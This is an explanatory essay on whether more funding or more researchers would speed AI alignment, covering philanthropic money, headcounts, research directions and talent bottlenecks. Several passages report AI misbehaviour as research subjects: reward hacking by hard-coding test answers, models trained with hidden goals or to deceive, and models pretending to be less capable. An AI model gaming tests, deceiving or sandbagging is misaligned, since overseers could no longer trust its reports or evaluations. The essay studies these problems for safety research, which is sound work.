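# Would more money or more researchers speed up AI alignment?

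## The question, the money and the people

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. It is part of AI safety, which also includes tests for dangerous abilities, computer security and policy. In 2015 perhaps thirty to fifty people worked on the catastrophic risks of AI. By the lowest recent count, about 1,100 people work on AI safety, and the field's largest funder expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. People disagree about whether this growth will bring a solution closer, because the researchers themselves do not agree on which lines of work are promising.

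### What would count as speeding it up

Definitions of alignment vary slightly. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023) defined it as ensuring that AI systems do what humans ask of them. *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, described a field that keeps the technology acting "in our interests". These aims can conflict, since people sometimes ask for things that harm themselves or others. Far more research bears on the public interest than on whether a system follows its developers' intentions, so the choice of definition also affects the size of the field.

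"Progress" is an even vaguer term. It can mean sooner results, a higher chance of success before very capable AI arrives, or simply more papers. Suppose that at the present level of effort, a dependable way to supervise systems smarter than their supervisors would arrive in 2034, and that extra funding would bring it forward to 2031. If companies deploy such systems in 2029, both dates are too late and the three-year gain may be worth very little. A different grant might leave the expected date unchanged but fund a second, independent approach in case the favoured one fails, which raises the chance of success. Papers are the easiest of the three to count but the least informative, because their number can double without changing the date or the odds. Some steps must also follow one another, and the time they take is called serial time. If one experiment has to finish before anyone knows what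 the next should be, ten more researchers will not shorten the wait.

Whether more money or more people would help is a question about marginal returns, meaning what the next dollar or researcher adds. These can differ greatly from average returns, which are everything the field has produced divided by everything that went into it. For example, if an institute's ten researchers produce twenty useful results a year, they average two each. If it hires an eleventh and the total rises to 20.5, the average is still about 1.9. An outsider might therefore expect about two more results from the next hire, though the eleventh added only half a result. If the eleventh needs so much supervision that the total falls to nineteen, the marginal return is minus one, while the average is still 1.7. The marginal return can also be higher than the average. If the ten had lacked an engineer to run their experiments,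 hiring one could add six results. Economists speak of diminishing returns when each further unit adds less than the one before, which is common but doesn't always happen.

Much of the evidence offered for funding AI safety concerns the average dollar spent. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* (2026), a guide from a career-advice nonprofit, credits philanthropy with some of the field's most influential work, including the forecast *AI 2027*, a widely cited graph from the testing organisation METR, and the MATS research fellowship. Those examples show that past funding produced results, but the next dollar has to go to a new project or to one that other funders declined. The guide warns grantmakers about adverse selection, since earlier funders may have had good reasons for turning a proposal down.

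### Five research directions and no common yardstick

Most technical work belongs to one of several research directions, each with its own assumptions about what would make AI safe.

In training on human feedback, workers compare a model's answers and engineers train a second model to predict those preferences. The first model then learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The method is standard in commercial chatbots, but it is known to reward whatever looks good to the workers, including errors they fail to notice.

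Interpretability is the attempt to read a model's internal computations by finding which patterns of activity in the network correspond to a concept or a plan. It is attractive because a person could then look for deception without relying on the model's answers.

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot check without help. For example, researchers have proposed having two models debate in front of a human judge, or having AI assistants split a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to verify.

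Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for a system to have goals, make decisions and accept correction. It mostly doesn't involve experiments on current models. Its supporters expect methods tuned on today's models to fail on far more capable ones unless a theory explains why those methods should keep working.

Evaluations test what models can do and what they tend to do, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon or whether it behaves differently when it appears to recognise a test. Because evaluations measure danger without removing it, some people count them as AI safety work but not as alignment.

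People often call the field pre-paradigmatic. The word goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" for the shared problems, methods and standards of success that let researchers in a mature science agree on what a good result is. Alignment researchers do not yet share these. Someone who works on agent foundations may accept every finding of an interpretability paper and still think the paper brings a solution no closer.

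An experiment planned at Anthropic, which Vox reported on in 2023, shows why progress in alignment is hard to measure. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, wanted to build a version of its Claude model with a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, then see whether training on human feedback would remove that goal. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said the training might well remove the deception, if only because naive deception is inefficient. Hubinger would then not know whether the standard method works against deception or the team had not tried hard enough to make the model deceptive. Vox commented that nobody knew which safety tools were essential, which were weak and which might do harm. Without that knowledge, a funder can count experiments but has no agreed way to measure what they achieved together.

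### The money

Philanthropy pays for most of the work done outside companies and governments, and the dominant funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until recently. It grew out of the giving of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, all donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017.

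The billion is a poor measure of what alignment researchers have to spend this year, because it covers several kinds of work and consists of commitments, which grantees often spend over several years. Epoch AI, which received $68 million, tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks, while Resolution, a new organisation that received $160 million, does alignment research in the strict sense. Epoch's grant runs for three years, and a recommendation of more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research covers two. Part of the money will also go on computing power and higher salaries, since Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for both. Raising a current researcher's pay may keep that person in the field, but it does not increase the number of researchers.

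80,000 Hours gives a higher figure for 2025, over $400 million from Coefficient Giving alone. According to a footnote, Coefficient Giving shared the number privately, and it was not public as of August 2026. Neither organisation has explained the difference of $50 million or more. The most likely reason is scope. The $351 million covers three named areas, and Coefficient Giving also runs a programme on AI policy, which a total for "AI safety" might well include. The amount paid out in a year can also differ from the amount committed. Either way the trend is the same, but the second figure does not independently confirm the first because both come from Coefficient Giving, which is also the main funder of 80,000 Hours and a former employer of the guide's author.

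The same guide estimates that philanthropists had given less than $5 billion in total to AI safety by mid-2026. So Coefficient Giving's commitments for this one year equal at least a fifth of that total.

Governments and companies now fund alignment research too, and the sums have grown quickly. In July 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the Alignment Project, an international research fund of a little over £15 million whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. In September 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit that the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, announced funding of "up to" C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reported the money as secured, but LawZero described the sum as a maximum. The Polish broadcaster TVN24 reported in *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga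 jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* (2026) that Canada's share is C$150 million and Germany's is €100 million. Before that, LawZero had raised just over US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

All of the LawZero money backs one idea, a system that Bengio's team calls Scientist AI. It would give evidence-based answers, pursue no goals of its own and be able to act as a guardrail on other AI systems. The funds will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. The ministers who announced the funding spoke about national sovereignty at least as much as about safety, which suggests that some of the money would not have gone to alignment without the sovereignty argument.

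NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that AI runs on, made its pledge in October 2026. It is giving computing power, although headlines such as CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* make it sound like cash. NVIDIA values the computing power at $250 million, or $50 million a year for five years, and will provide it through its British cloud partners. Most of it will go to the wider British community working on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some will go to university groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College, whose work includes new AI architectures and robotics as well as safety. NVIDIA also donated computing resources to LawZero in July, according to LawZero. Gifts of this kind help researchers who need computing power to run their experiments, but they don't help theorists or pay salaries.

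### The forecast

Much larger sums may follow, because two AI companies have made their founders, staff and affiliated charities very rich. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026) valued the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI at about $220 billion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Associated Press, published by KSL, November 2026) valued that pledge at $112 billion at the IPO price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches its employees' gifts of equity. Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the resulting philanthropy would total $37 billion to $100 billion a year.

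That range covers every cause, from global health to animal welfare, and it depends on guesses about what the shares will be worth and how fast their owners will give. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, discussed both in *What should we do about all this AI money?* (2026), a conversation published by Asterisk. Berger thought the order of magnitude reasonable. He estimated perhaps $400 billion in philanthropic assets and an annual spending rate of around 10%, which gives $40 billion a year, but stressed that the range of possible outcomes is very wide. Reich replied that wealthy Americans have tended to give only 1% to 1.5% a year, and that advisers will encourage newly rich employees to put the money in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no deadline for paying it out. He also said the forecast could be too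 low, because donors who expect AI to transform the world within ten years have every reason to spend before it does.

The spending rate matters a great deal. At Reich's historical rates, the same $400 billion would yield $4 billion to $6 billion a year. If AI safety received, for illustration, a twentieth of that, it would gain $200 million to $300 million, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. A twentieth of Berger's $40 billion would be $2 billion, which would triple the field's largest source of funds. The money will not all come at once, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

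The OpenAI Foundation's plans so far suggest that alignment will get a modest share of its money. Fortune (2026) reported that the foundation's $1 billion pledge in March would support life sciences and health research and soften the effects of AI on jobs, the economy and mental health. According to Fortune, the pledge followed a $25 billion commitment to similar causes. OpenAI also described plans to fund AI model safety through independent testing, stronger industry standards and foundational research. But model safety is one of four areas in the foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*, alongside biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The same document calls the technical alignment problem "only one part of the puzzle", and contrasts this with the early OpenAI team's belief that a good outcome depended mainly on solving it.

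### The people

Headcounts are much less reliable than the funding totals. The most widely used come from Stephen McAleese. In 2022 he estimated that there were about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. One FTE is one person's full-time work, so two half-time researchers count as one. In 2025 he estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,100 in all.

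He listed organisations and estimated how many safety staff each had. He used an AI research tool to find candidates, looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, and then made what he called an intuitive guess. The 2025 lists held about 70 technical organisations and between 45 and 50 non-technical ones.

The field grew from 400 people to 1,100 in three years, but alignment grew more slowly. Of the 700 extra people, 400 do non-technical work, while technical staff doubled, which is about 26% a year. Some of the increase also comes from better counting, because McAleese's second list includes organisations that he missed in the first. He then fitted a curve to the new data and got a growth rate of 21% for technical staff. But the curve gives every organisation its present size from the day it was founded, so it shows Google DeepMind with thirty safety researchers in 2010. This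 inflates the early years and makes growth look slower than it was.

The people on his technical list are also spread unevenly over the research directions. Organisations that he labelled as interpretability had about 120 people and those labelled as evaluations had 100. Agent foundations had eight, after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed its research programme in that field in 2024. The labels are crude, because all forty people he credited to Anthropic count as interpretability, but no relabelling would close a gap that large.

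Most critics think the totals are too low. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, speaking personally, said that even a figure of about 1,400 would be an underestimate, because McAleese undercounts safety staff inside AI companies and misses academics who do relevant work without belonging to a safety organisation. The grantmaker had no newer count. The totals also include some overcounting. One Cambridge institute is listed as having 25 people, but a member thought that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant, and another organisation appears twice in the technical list.

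The complaint about company staff can be roughly checked. Olson's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), as summarised in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, counted about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. McAleese counted 25 people at OpenAI, and 105 across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, even with his non-technical list included. Replacing his company figure with hers would raise the total for the field to nearly 1,400, before adding any academics. Her count is about half a year later than his and does not define safety work, so it may include people who handle everyday misuse of chatbots. Still, the eight-to-one difference at OpenAI is too large for hiring alone to explain, which supports the grantmaker's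 first objection.

Broader definitions give higher totals. The EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources*, a secondary compilation, cites an 80,000 Hours estimate that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks if researchers at large companies and universities are included. Whether that number is small depends on the comparison. In a discussion of his figures, McAleese gave two extremes, the Apollo programme, which involved about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, which one person discovered.

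The levels of funding and staffing are uncertain by a factor of two or more, but the difference in their growth rates is harder to dismiss. Coefficient Giving's annual commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. When McAleese last counted, technical staff were growing by roughly a quarter each year. The number of researchers could have kept pace with funding only if his figures greatly understated that growth.

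People who know these figures well draw four conclusions. Some hold that both money and people help now, because good projects lack funds and staff and there may be little time left. Others think the field now lacks experienced people who can lead research, train newcomers and judge proposals, rather than money. A more sceptical group argues that neither will help much until researchers can tell good alignment work from bad, since a larger field would only produce more work that nobody can assess. And some believe that more research can do harm, by making AI systems more capable or commercially useful, or by giving companies the confidence to build dangerous systems sooner.

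## The case that more money and more people help now

The case for rapid growth starts with the claim that AI safety has more useful work than people to do it. In September 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking in AI safety and biosecurity wrote of the two fields that "there are more promising projects than there are people to work on them". Someone in that position has a stake in the answer, but also sees more proposals than almost anyone else.

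### Work that is ready to do

In a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky listed 39 projects and said of alignment research that the field should "shovel people into it, shovel money into it". Karnofsky co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic. Around 2016, he said, AI systems were too weak to make interesting subjects for alignment experiments. Researchers mostly theorised, while others raised awareness or recruited, and nobody could easily tell whether any of it was working. Open Philanthropy paid for alignment research in those years, but Karnofsky didn't expect much from it. By 2025, he said, researchers could reproduce a model's misbehaviour, try to fix it and measure it again, which he calls "well-scoped object-level work".

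One of Karnofsky's examples concerns reward hacking, which means satisfying the test instead of doing the task. A model asked to write a program may write the expected answers into the code so that the program appears to work. It is difficult to remove every training exercise that rewards this trick, so researchers have tried telling the model during training that such tricks are fine, and telling it in real use that they are not. The idea is that training then reinforces behavior the model was allowed, which should be less likely to spread into general disobedience. Karnofsky said the method apparently works to some extent. Other projects on his list include training models to be deceptive to test ways of catching them, and finding out whether a model can pretend to be less capable than it is.

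A team doing this kind of work can tell whether it succeeded by counting the tricks before and after, but the count applies only to the model it worked on. Karnofsky warned that a fall in reward hacking could mean that the model had become better at hiding it, though he thought current models too unreliable to hide it completely. His list shows that many more people could work on tasks with a clear end point, which was not true ten years ago. It doesn't show that finishing those tasks will lead sooner to a method that works on much more capable systems. Several of the projects are also outside alignment, such as those on computer security and the welfare of AI models. Karnofsky acknowledged that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. That matters more for his argument for working at Anthropic than for whether the projects exist, which other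 researchers can check.

Supporters of growth also think that slow progress so far is a poor reason to stop hiring. By Stephen McAleese's count, the field still had only about 300 full-time technical workers in 2022. Researchers who struggle with a problem every day may also be bad at judging how close they are to solving it. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. This example is a reason to be less confident that alignment is far from solved, but it doesn't show that a solution is near, because many problems that looked fifty years away did take that long.

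### Money now or money in two years

According to Coefficient Giving, organisations need time to expand, hire and plan, so a grant today is worth more than the same grant in two years. Suppose a lab of 20 people can train enough newcomers to grow by at most half each year. With a grant today, it would have 45 people in two years. If the grant came in two years, the lab would still have 20 people then and would need two more years to reach 45. A larger grant would not remove the delay, because the lab could not train newcomers any faster.

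Two forecasts make the argument urgent. The first is that AI able to transform society may arrive within the next few years. Coefficient Giving's head of grantmaking has moved towards that view because of rapid technical progress, the companies' revenue growth and daily use of the systems, but adds that most of the work would be worth doing even if such AI arrives later. The second is that much more philanthropic money is coming. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving hiring post from May 2026, described dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years. If that money arrives when there are only a handful of capable organisations to fund, much of it will go unspent or go to weak projects. Money that helps to build good organisations now could therefore improve how people spend much larger sums later.

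Waiting has value because a funder in 2028 will know more about which approaches failed, and an organisation that has hired eighty people around one idea cannot easily switch to another. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends mainly on how soon systems far beyond human ability arrive. If they are two or three years away, what the funder learns by waiting will come too late to use. If they are fifteen years away, it may be sensible to spend two years finding out where to put the money. The argument from calendar time is strong for hiring and training people, but weak for computing power, which usually gets cheaper.

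### Backing several approaches at once

Supporters of growth argue that disagreement about what will work is a reason to expand the field. If nobody can tell which of five approaches is right, a funder who puts everything into one will probably choose wrongly. Spreading the money across all five slows each of them, but only one has to succeed. On this view, extra researchers help by taking up ideas that nobody would otherwise work on, and they help most in the areas with the fewest people. Five more people would increase McAleese's count for agent foundations by more than half, and his count for interpretability by about 4%.

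AI companies have accepted a version of this argument. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, the British-led research fund. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that alignment research needs to "scale diversity" as well as keep pace with AI, and that no single organisation can make sure very capable AI is safe.

However, the approaches have to differ in how they might fail. Geoffrey Irving had worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute when Reed (2026) interviewed him. He expects OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all to combine training for good character, some form of scalable oversight, and close monitoring. Irving thinks the combination could work. But all of the companies' evidence comes from systems that are still below human level in important respects, and he expects a marked change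 once models surpass their supervisors. If good behaviour does not persist after that, several companies' plans could fail together, and funding all of them would have given much less protection than their number suggests.

New people also have to spread out across different approaches. Critics of fast growth observe that newcomers need mentors and tend to take up their mentors' agendas, and that large communities become wary of odd ideas. In 2022, when the field was much smaller, some of its members already complained that it was producing many new groups but hardly any new agendas, though others saw those groups as a surge in exploration. McAleese later found crowding in interpretability and evaluations, which gives the critics some support. Growth won't automatically make the field more varied, so funders who want variety have to deliberately fund neglected approaches.

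### What $160 million buys at Resolution

Coefficient Giving did this in July 2026 with its $160 million grant to Resolution, a nonprofit that Irving and others had started the month before. Pirate Wires (2026) quoted Coefficient Giving's Alexander Berger calling the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Of the total, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The two sides took six weeks from their first conversation to a confirmed grant.

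Most of Resolution's founders came from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the Alignment Project, or from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies alignment with singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. They plan to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Eighty would be about 13% of the technical safety staff that McAleese counted in 2025. Resolution will use its money to pay salaries well above the usual level in universities and nonprofits, though it won't match the shares that AI companies offer. It will also buy computing power for small and medium experiments and for AI systems that do part of the research, and spend a small fraction of the money on outside projects. Each research director will choose a team and a direction, within a set of bets that the founders say could all fail.

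The founders want reasons to expect a system to be safe before anyone trains it. Testing alone does not satisfy Irving, who gave Reed the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot he worked on around 2022. Sparrow mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist statements. After the team also trained it to write poetry, its factual answers stayed free of racism, but it was very willing to write racist poems. Developers who find such a gap in a chatbot can change the training and try again, but they may not get a second try with a system more capable than they are.

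A theorem could provide some of the missing confidence. For example, researchers might prove that, with enough training time and data, a certain training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions, since it does not expect to prove it for real neural networks, and then to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as it can. Even complete success would therefore leave a gap between the proof and the trained network. Irving also values negative results. Proof that a popular method faces a fundamental obstacle could persuade companies to drop it, or give governments a reason to slow development.

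The founders think universities and small nonprofits already do good theoretical work, but they worry that ideas spread slowly between separate groups while AI companies improve their systems through quick rounds of experiment. If groups share results every six months and superhuman AI arrives in three years, they will have six chances to combine their work, which is where the founders expect many useful results to come from. For example, game theorists might show that in debate, a method of scalable oversight, two competing models do best when both are honest. That result is useless if training never leads the models to that outcome, and checking whether it does requires a learning theorist. If the two researchers worked in the same building, they could discuss the problem in an afternoon instead of waiting six months to exchange results.

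The grant adds fewer researchers to the field than Resolution's planned size suggests. Its founders already worked on alignment, and it plans to hire mostly experienced people rather than those who need a lot of mentoring. The founders admit that this may worsen the shortage of experienced people elsewhere. If forty researchers leave other alignment teams to join, the field gains only what better pay, equipment and colleagues add to their work. The condition on the last $52 million suggests that the funder was unsure whether money alone would bring in enough good staff.

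Grants this large also conflict somewhat with the argument for making many separate bets. The full grant to Resolution and the more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research total over $230 million, about two-thirds of what Coefficient Giving committed to the whole area in 2025. Resolution's independent research directors are meant to preserve some variety, but they share a chief scientist and, for now, a single funder.

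### A third of the research budget

Supporters of growth also compare safety funding with investment in the AI industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025, roughly 800 times what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year. This comparison overstates the gap, because the larger figure covers AI businesses of every kind and the smaller one leaves out other funders and the companies' own safety teams. But even if total safety spending were ten times Coefficient Giving's figure, the ratio would still be about eighty to one.

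The best-known proposal for narrowing the gap is in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 authors called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They argued that developers can make systems more capable by using more computing power, whereas many safety problems need research of their own. They thought more research might well make progress because few people had tried, but wrote that nobody knew whether technical work could solve the problems in time.

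The third was meant to cover not only alignment but also reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and defending against misuse, so a company could reach the target while spending modestly on controlling very capable systems.

No major AI company appears to have adopted the target. Geoffrey Hinton later told CBS News that companies should devote "like a third" of their computing power to safety research. CBS News asked the AI labs in its report what share they used, and none gave a number. The nearest public figure is Olson's 3.4% for safety staff, about a tenth of the proposed share. Staff numbers are a weak guide to budgets because AI companies spend so heavily on computing, and a safety team may use more or less of it than its share of staff would suggest.

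Other evidence on company priorities is discouraging. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave none of nine companies a grade above D+ for existential safety, a category that includes technical safety research and support for outside researchers. It also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their systems approached agreed danger limits. Three of the seven reviewers, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, helped write the one-third proposal, so the low grades are not an independent judgement of that proposal. The changes to the pause promises are easier to verify than the grades.

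A small share shows neglect, but it supports more spending only if there is useful work to fund, so the comparison depends on Karnofsky's claim about ready projects. It also doesn't settle who should spend the money. Irving told Reed that safety researchers inside AI companies face diminishing returns because their many colleagues would partly cover their work if they left. He thinks many of them would achieve more in government or at a nonprofit. Irving now runs research at a nonprofit that is hiring, which may bias him, but his reasoning follows the usual logic of marginal returns. If he is right, a third of company budgets would buy less progress than the same money spent elsewhere.

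### Dollars and progress

Critics can object that all this measures effort rather than results. A funder that reports its growth in dollars may come to favour whatever work can use the most money, and Coefficient Giving sometimes describes its work in dollars. The *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* post told applicants that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million.

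Coefficient Giving replies that its goal is progress on the problems, and that it puts impact ahead of the amount it spends when the two conflict. It expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to protect its most important bets. It says the dollar totals are a proxy for how many opportunities its staff are excited about.

The refusals are some evidence that the organisation does not fund everything it can, and weaker evidence that it chooses well. In the comments on the hiring post, one person named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that they thought could each put another $10 million to good use. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker declined to discuss particular groups, but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still lack money. It might be looking for other funders to avoid depending on one, or waiting for staff to examine its request. Another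 reason, and the only one of these that judges the value of the work, is that its extra work might do some good but fall short of the return Coefficient Giving requires.

If that judgement is sound, another funder's money would still achieve something, though less per dollar than the grants already made. But the ranking rests on the staff's excitement, which the dollar totals are also supposed to reflect, so neither can confirm the other. Quick decisions make the ranking harder to trust. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute went through twelve days after the first conversation. Speed may be right when time is short, but to show that its choices bring results sooner, Coefficient Giving would have to compare the outcomes of the good proposals it funded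 with those of the good proposals it refused.

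## The case that experienced people, not money, are scarce

Coefficient Giving has more money than its staff can give away, and in September 2026 it named staff time as the main obstacle to doing more good. Many AI safety organisations describe a similar problem in hiring. They get plenty of applications, but few from people who can lead a project, train newcomers or tell a promising plan from a weak one. On this view, a larger budget helps only slowly, because experience takes years to acquire and the people who have it already have jobs.

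### Why juniors don't become seniors

A newcomer to alignment research usually needs someone more experienced to suggest problems, notice when an experiment can't answer the question, and say when to drop an idea. A senior researcher can do this well for only a few people at a time. Once an organisation's senior researchers have as many juniors as they can handle, the organisation can either let supervision get worse or hire only people who need hardly any. Most choose the second. The juniors they turn away don't get the experience that would have made them senior researchers, so the shortage of senior researchers continues.

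Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers, each can train three juniors at once, and training takes three years. At first the field can produce about 100 new seniors a year, however much money it has. If each senior takes only one junior, the number falls to about 33. An organisation may still be acting sensibly if it leaves training to others, because it pays the full cost of training a junior who may then leave for another employer.

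The fullest account of this pattern comes from John Teichman, who interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for the MATS fellowship in the last three months of 2025. He found that technical organisations wanted people who could set their own direction and contribute immediately, because a poor hire would use up supervision they couldn't spare. To find them, employers relied most on having worked with the candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had, ahead of interviews, qualifications and even publications. They learned little from university references, because professors praise all their students highly.

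Employers recruit from fellowships partly because mentors there have time to watch newcomers work. But a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Some organisations wanted four-week trials instead, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

Teichman described his findings as impressions, not a quantitative study. He didn't report how many people held each view, and he spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. He also didn't measure how many juniors a senior can supervise before quality suffers, although the argument depends on that number. MATS has a stake in the answer too, because it trains people for these jobs and depends on donations. BlueDot, which also trains people for the field, reached a similar conclusion from separate interviews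 in *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. Those employers most wanted people who could own and lead work independently. Some large organisations faced an obstacle other than supervision. Teichman found that they had room for more staff but couldn't get internal approval for the posts.

### The people employers want

In a 2024 MATS report drawing on 31 interviews, yams, Jones and colleagues name three types of researcher, which they warn blur as researchers gain experience. Iterators run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. Connectors join theory to experiment and create new agendas. Amplifiers know enough about research to contribute to it but are best at managing people and projects.

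Employers of technical researchers mostly asked for Iterators in 2024 and still did in late 2025, but their hiring may not reflect what the field needs most. As yams and colleagues explained, a small organisation usually exists to pursue one founder's idea, so it has little use for someone with a different one. An interviewee added that there were already many "idea guys" without very good ideas. There may therefore be no employer looking for a researcher who could open a new direction, even if that direction would be valuable. Teichman thought that training people who can set an agenda may be worth more to the field than training people to carry one out. Most of the technical organisations he interviewed expected to value Connectors more within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. MATS hasn't formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, so it is hard to know how much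 weight to give such expectations.

Teichman's interviewees also found it especially hard to teach research taste, the ability to tell which questions are worth working on before the results are in. A course can teach someone to run an experiment, but people seem to learn which experiments to run mainly by choosing badly and having someone point it out. That feedback again takes a senior person's time.

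Managers are scarce as well. The 38 leaders of AI safety organisations who answered 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) struggled to find chiefs of staff (who take over part of an executive's work), people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, one expert finds good programme managers much harder to hire than researchers because fewer people want the job.

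Weronika Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) includes 349 leadership roles from the 80,000 Hours job board. Of these, 52% listed management among the main skills and only 9% listed research. Many senior jobs never reach a job board, and an advertisement that leaves out research may still assume some knowledge of it. Zurek believes that a large share of the leaders of AI safety nonprofits are or were researchers. But if leading an organisation is mostly management, the field is using these people badly, because budgets and hiring take time they could spend supervising.

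### Two thousand fellows a year

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Zurek found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of their applicants. She still expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish a fellowship in 2026, about twice as many as Stephen McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. If a third of them wanted to stay, employers would have to grow by well over half in one year to hire them. The acceptance rates come from research that Zurek had not yet published, and she had been in the field for only four months.

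Many applicants try several programmes, so a 3% acceptance rate doesn't mean that 97% of the talent goes to waste. Someone who applied to ten, with an independent 3% chance at each, would have about a 26% chance of getting into at least one. The rate also doesn't show how many rejected applicants would have done well.

Many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, which is better evidence of waste. Either the remaining applicants aren't good enough, or the selectors can't tell which ones are. Zurek leans towards the second explanation for at least some applicants. The largest programmes receive thousands of applications, which leaves little time for each, and even the best selection methods predict performance only moderately well. She suggests that programmes share the names of people they nearly accepted, which would cost very little.

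MATS shows how far money can expand training. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025), a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 supported MATS when it was a side project by some students. The first cohort had five fellows, and cohorts now have around 100. MATS admits 4% to 7% of applicants.

The size of a cohort depends on mentors as well as money. In one round MATS planned for 80 fellows and chose mentors by its advisers' ratings, with cut-offs set partly to keep standards up and partly to reach the planned number. Some mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them. With a bigger budget MATS could have accepted lower-rated mentors, but it couldn't have given the best ones more time.

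### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

A grantmaker finds, judges and recommends projects for a funder. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this full time for AI safety. He spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If they direct $1 billion a year, that averages roughly $17 million to $33 million each.

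Hazell had worked as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years. He regularly saw the team reject proposals that were plausibly good enough to fund, or leave them waiting, because nobody had time to examine them properly. Coefficient Giving later paused an open call for proposals on AI governance, partly so that staff could spend more time creating new projects.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, used this as an argument for joining his team. Donors want to give more than their advisers can investigate. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, the millions that person would have directed usually go unspent for another year. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, the post often stays empty because there may be no one else Coefficient Giving is willing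 to hire. A new grantmaker who directs over $30 million in the first year can therefore fund far more research than one researcher could do.

The $30 million is the amount a newcomer directs, and some of it would have reached the same organisations anyway. Coefficient Giving (2026), announcing the same hiring round, reported that each grantmaker directs an average of "$10M+" a year, though it said that many direct far more in their first year. That average includes biosecurity staff and is only a lower bound, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they leave it very uncertain how much one more hire adds.

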